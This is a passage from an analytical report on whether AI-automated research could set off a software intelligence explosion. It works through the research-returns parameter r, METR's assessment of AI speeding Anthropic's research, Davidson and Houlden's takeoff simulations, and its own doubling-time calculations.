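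Even so, r could be below one. The test for self-sustaining acceleration holds compute and human labour constant, but Anthropic's research inputs were growing. When inputs grow steadily, feedback too weak to sustain acceleration can still permanently raise the pace to 1/(1 − r) times its old level. The table shows this for λ and β of 0.6, with research input from outside the loop tripling every year. AI starts to contribute at the beginning of the first year, and ε stays constant from then on.

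| r | Pace of software progress after a year | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 1.9 times | No limit |
| 1.2 | 2.4 times | No limit |

An r of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace, and an r of 0.67 triples it. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, with r at about 0.6, is therefore compatible with a large acceleration. But it doesn't explain the speed of the change, since even an r of 1.2 produces less than a threefold rise within a year in this example.

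The difference could have several causes. The first coding agents that researchers could rely on may have brought a one-time gain in productivity. Anthropic's larger training runs also produced more capable assistants, but gains from this source would end if compute stopped growing. ε may also have risen during the year, as the calibration suggests. METR's overall figure can't separate these explanations, and only the last is a rise in r.

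The latest staff surveys seem to favour a rising ε, but METR treats them as very weak evidence. In October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those answers are accurate, productivity rose by more than 15% per point unless the newer model scored more than about five points higher. METR doubts the answers because staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. If the company's research had become 12 times as productive, it should also have sped up more than METR found.

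Most of the work still involved people directing AI assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The data therefore come from the period of partial automation, when ε should be rising anyway.

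METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. That counts against an imminent collapse in r, but METR has little confidence in the finding and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Scripps News also reports disagreements within METR's team (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, which would need to report software efficiency and research input separately, for more than one period, to show whether r is changing.

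## How much takeoff speed depends on the answer

No measurement yet shows whether r is rising or falling. Takeoff models can still show how much a change would matter, because they turn any path for r into a forecast of how fast software improves.

### What the simulations predict

Davidson and Houlden's simulations for Forethought begin when AI takes over all the research at a developer whose compute then stays fixed. They ran the model many times with different inputs and counted how often software alone produced several years of progress in a short period. They define a year of progress as the total AI gain in a typical recent year, half from better software and half from more compute. Software alone must therefore improve by six years' worth at its recent pace to deliver three years of overall progress. By their measure, software has recently doubled every three months, so three years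 of progress takes 24 doublings and ten years takes 80.

| | 3 years or more within one year | 10 years or more within one year | 3 years or more within four months | 10 years or more within four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual build-up | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |
| No acceleration or slowing (arithmetic) | 60% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

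Davidson and Houlden advise taking only the first digit seriously, and round the main one-year results to 60% and 20%. For scale, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after ChatGPT. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but they rule out thirty times without a major change of paradigm. No value of r could produce that in their model, because thirty years of progress exceeds the highest ceiling they consider.

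The last row of the table, which does not come from a simulation, shows what would happen if automation sped up research once, r stayed at exactly one and software never came near its ceiling. Research would then have to become at least 6 times faster to fit three years of progress into one, and at least 20 times faster to fit in ten years. Davidson and Houlden draw the speed-up from a log-uniform distribution between 2 and 32, so the chances of reaching these thresholds are 60% and 17%.

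Those are almost the same as the simulated results for one year. The match is partly luck, because the gains in runs with a high r roughly cancel the losses in runs with a low r. Because of the match, the 60% and 20% figures provide little information about acceleration. Over four months, the simulations differ much more from the last row, so r has a larger effect on how much progress happens in the fastest few months than on how much happens in a year.

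The retraining variant dampens any acceleration, because shortening training runs uses up some of the software gains. When progress slows, training runs can lengthen again, which softens the slowdown. These two effects nearly cancel, so the results hardly change.

The gradual variant comes closer to testing a different r. It raises the median starting r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling from 11 years of progress to 14. The chance of ten years of progress within one year nearly doubles, while the chance of three years of progress in that time rises by only a few percentage points. Because both inputs changed, the variant doesn't show how much of the increase came from r.

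### Sensitivity of the 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 model covers an earlier period, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, so most of its takeoff happens while people still do part of the research. In the results Open Philanthropy published, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and 80% of runs have a takeoff of between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Davidson moved each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed, then ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff speed. The compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task had the largest effect, followed by the gap between that amount and the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks. The penalty on parallel research, which corresponds to λ, ranked third, and the returns to software research fourth. His best guess for those returns was 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative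 research spending.

The first two inputs set the distance AI has to cover, and the model is very sensitive to them. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement by a factor of 100,000, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. His summary gives no comparable figure for software returns. In his best-guess scenario, AI shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5 by helping with research and raising economic output, but that reduction includes the effects of hardware, spending and automation as well as r.

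Software returns also matter most near the end of takeoff. In the median run, software doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years at two years away, and every 0.2 years at one year away. Much of the acceleration that r governs would therefore happen after takeoff, as defined here, has ended. Davidson expects the next step, from full automation to superintelligence, to take less than a year.

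This kind of ranking can miss the combined effects of inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanies the model, calls the analysis a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Scott Alexander tried the interactive version for Astral Codex Ten and found that most changes affected when the explosion happened but didn't prevent it. He could prevent it by making parallel research nearly useless or bottlenecks very strong. But the model's cautious preset also prevented it, even after he restored those two inputs to their normal values. Several moderately pessimistic inputs may therefore prevent an explosion together even if none would alone.

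### Rising, constant and falling returns

None of these results shows what happens if r rises. The example below applies Davidson and Houlden's rule to paths they did not simulate, so its figures are this report's own calculations, not published estimates.

The example uses their median inputs. Software has been doubling every three months, automation makes it improve 8 times as fast, and p, the product of λ and ε, is 0.3. The first doubling therefore takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. In the table, r starts at 1.2 and changes by the same amount after each doubling.

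| Path of r | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | The twentieth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.06 | 3.0 months | 4.3 months | 2 days |
| Stays at 1.2 | 3.2 months | 5.5 months | 6 days |
| Falls by 0.06 | 3.7 months | 88 months | 59 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, and the fastest path gets there only three weeks before the slowest. The rising path reaches twenty doublings about five weeks sooner than it would with a constant r, while the falling path reaches them nearly seven years later. The falling path takes 88 months in total, and two-thirds of that time is spent on the last doubling.

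A rising r saves so little time partly because progress is already fast. With r constant, the second ten doublings take only 2.3 months, so higher returns could save at most that much over those doublings. The rule also limits the gain, because 1/r stays above zero however high r goes, so each doubling takes at least 81% as long as the last. Even with an infinite r from the start, twenty doublings would take 2.0 months.

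The losses have no such limit, because 1/r grows without bound as r approaches zero. When r is 0.12, each doubling takes 4.6 times as long as the one before.

The 81% floor applies when r rises because β falls towards zero. It does not hold if β turns negative or if r rises because ε rises. If β stays at 0.25 and r follows the same path because ε grows, twenty doublings take 3.8 months instead of 4.3, since ε raises p as well as r, but the saving is still only weeks.

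#### A more distant ceiling

A fall of 0.06 per doubling is far steeper than Davidson and Houlden's median assumption. It puts the ceiling 20 doublings away, or two and a half years of overall AI progress, whereas their median ceiling is 11 years of progress away. Those 11 years equal 88 doublings if they refer to all AI progress, and 44 if they refer to software alone. The first reading fits their results better, because under the second even their most distant ceiling would allow only eight years of overall progress, and no run could have reached ten.

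With 88 doublings to go, r falls by about 0.014 at each one. The next table uses that slope in both directions.

| Path of r from 1.2 | 3 years of progress (24 doublings) | 10 years of progress (80 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.014 | 5.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Stays at 1.2 | 6.2 months | 10.3 months |
| Falls by 0.014 | 7.3 months | More than a million years |

Whether r rises or falls changes the time needed for three years of progress by less than two months, but it determines whether ten years of progress happens at all. If r falls, software makes about 4.4 years of progress in the first twelve months and then keeps slowing down, because r has been below one since the fifteenth doubling.

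The middle row is close to an alternative that Davidson and Houlden mention, in which returns hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its ceiling. With every other input at its median, ten years of progress would then fit into a single year. Their estimate of roughly 20% for that outcome could be much too low if r stays level, but they don't test this in either of their variants. If returns collapse early instead, as in the steep example, software stops improving after two and a half years' worth of progress and never reaches three.

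### When slowing progress starts to accelerate

A rising r matters more when it starts below one, because it can end a slowdown. The table repeats the first calculation with r starting at 0.8.

| Path of r | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.06 | 4.0 months | 6.5 months |
| Stays at 0.8 | 4.8 months | 12.8 months |
| Falls by 0.06 | 8.2 months | Never, because software reaches its ceiling after 13 |

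Over twenty doublings, the rising path now saves more than six months, compared with five weeks when r started at 1.2. Progress slows at first, and then accelerates once r has passed one. If r rises by the same amount each time, the turning point comes after

number of doublings = (1 − starting r) / rise in r per doubling

If r starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.06 with each doubling of software, it reaches 1 after 3.3 doublings. The fifth doubling is the longest, taking 11% longer than the first. By the tenth, software is doubling faster than at the start. The same formula with the signs reversed gives the point at which a falling r ends an acceleration.

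The delay depends heavily on how steeply r rises and how far below one it begins.

| Starting r | Rise per doubling | Doublings before the turn | Time before the turn | Longest doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 1.3 months | 11% longer |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 10 | 4.4 months | 31% longer |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 20 | 10.5 months | 66% longer |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 10 | 9.2 months | 3.5 times as long |

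In the third row, doublings keep getting longer for more than ten months before the first one gets shorter. Someone who saw only the doubling times could reasonably conclude that the explosion had fizzled out. The increases in doubling time would be shrinking, from 5% at first to well under 1% near the turn, but noisy data could easily hide that trend.

Some turning points come too late to matter. If r starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.01 with each doubling, it needs 60 doublings to reach one, and by then a single doubling would take about 26 years. If there is a ceiling and it is close enough, r may also start to fall before it passes one, because it has to reach zero at the ceiling.

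### Inputs that can matter more than the slope

The next table shows how long three years of progress takes when one input changes and the others stay at Davidson and Houlden's medians. With every input at its median, including the falling r, it takes 7.3 months.

| Input | Less favourable value | More favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 29 months | 1.8 months |
| Starting r (0.4 or 3.6) | More than 600 years | 2.7 months |
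| Distance to the ceiling (6 or 16 years of progress) | 9.3 months | 6.9 months |
| p (0.15 or 0.6) | 8.1 months | 6.0 months |
| Direction of r (falls or rises by 0.014 per doubling) | 7.3 months | 5.6 months |

If automation's initial speed-up of research is twice as large, every doubling takes half as long on every path. Raising the initial speed-up from 8 to 16 saves more time than reversing the direction in which r changes. The initial speed-up therefore matters more than later changes in returns for forecasting how soon three years of progress will arrive.

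The starting value of r matters most when it is low. A starting value of 0.8 stretches the time needed for the same progress to 27 months, and 0.4 makes that progress practically unreachable. A high starting value has a much smaller effect, for the same reason that rising returns do. The starting value is also one of the least certain inputs. In Tadepalli's model, for instance, the poorly measured rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than all the other inputs combined.

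The ceiling has little effect on the first three years of progress if it is at least six years away. It becomes decisive if it is closer, or if the question is about ten years of progress.

The slope of r matters most when r starts slightly below one or when the forecast covers many years of progress. In the first case, a modest rise can turn a slowdown into an acceleration within a few months. In the second, small changes can accumulate over dozens of doublings. If r starts well above one and the forecast covers a few years, r could rise, fall gently or stay level without changing the result by more than a few weeks.

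### What the example leaves out

Compute stays fixed throughout. If it kept growing at its recent pace, it would add about half a year of progress to every calendar year and also let AI researchers run more experiments. The direct gain would be small in a fast explosion. Over the 7.3 months of the median case, compute growth would add just under four months of progress to the three years of progress made without it.

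A shortage of compute for experiments could have a larger effect. The example keeps p at 0.3, so a given percentage increase in AI researchers is always equally useful. If experiments became the bottleneck, ε would fall, lowering both p and r. Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the shortage has a good chance of not slowing an explosion until its late stages. If he is right, the first few years of progress would look much like the example, and the shortage would mostly affect the ten-year figures.

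The example also lets every software improvement take effect immediately. Applying Davidson and Houlden's retraining rule to the constant path adds only about three days to the 6.2 months needed for three years of progress. But that rule lets training runs become as short as necessary to keep up with research. If a run can't take less than three months, the developer has time for two complete runs in 6.2 months, and any improvements that require a new model have to wait for one of those runs, whatever the value of r.
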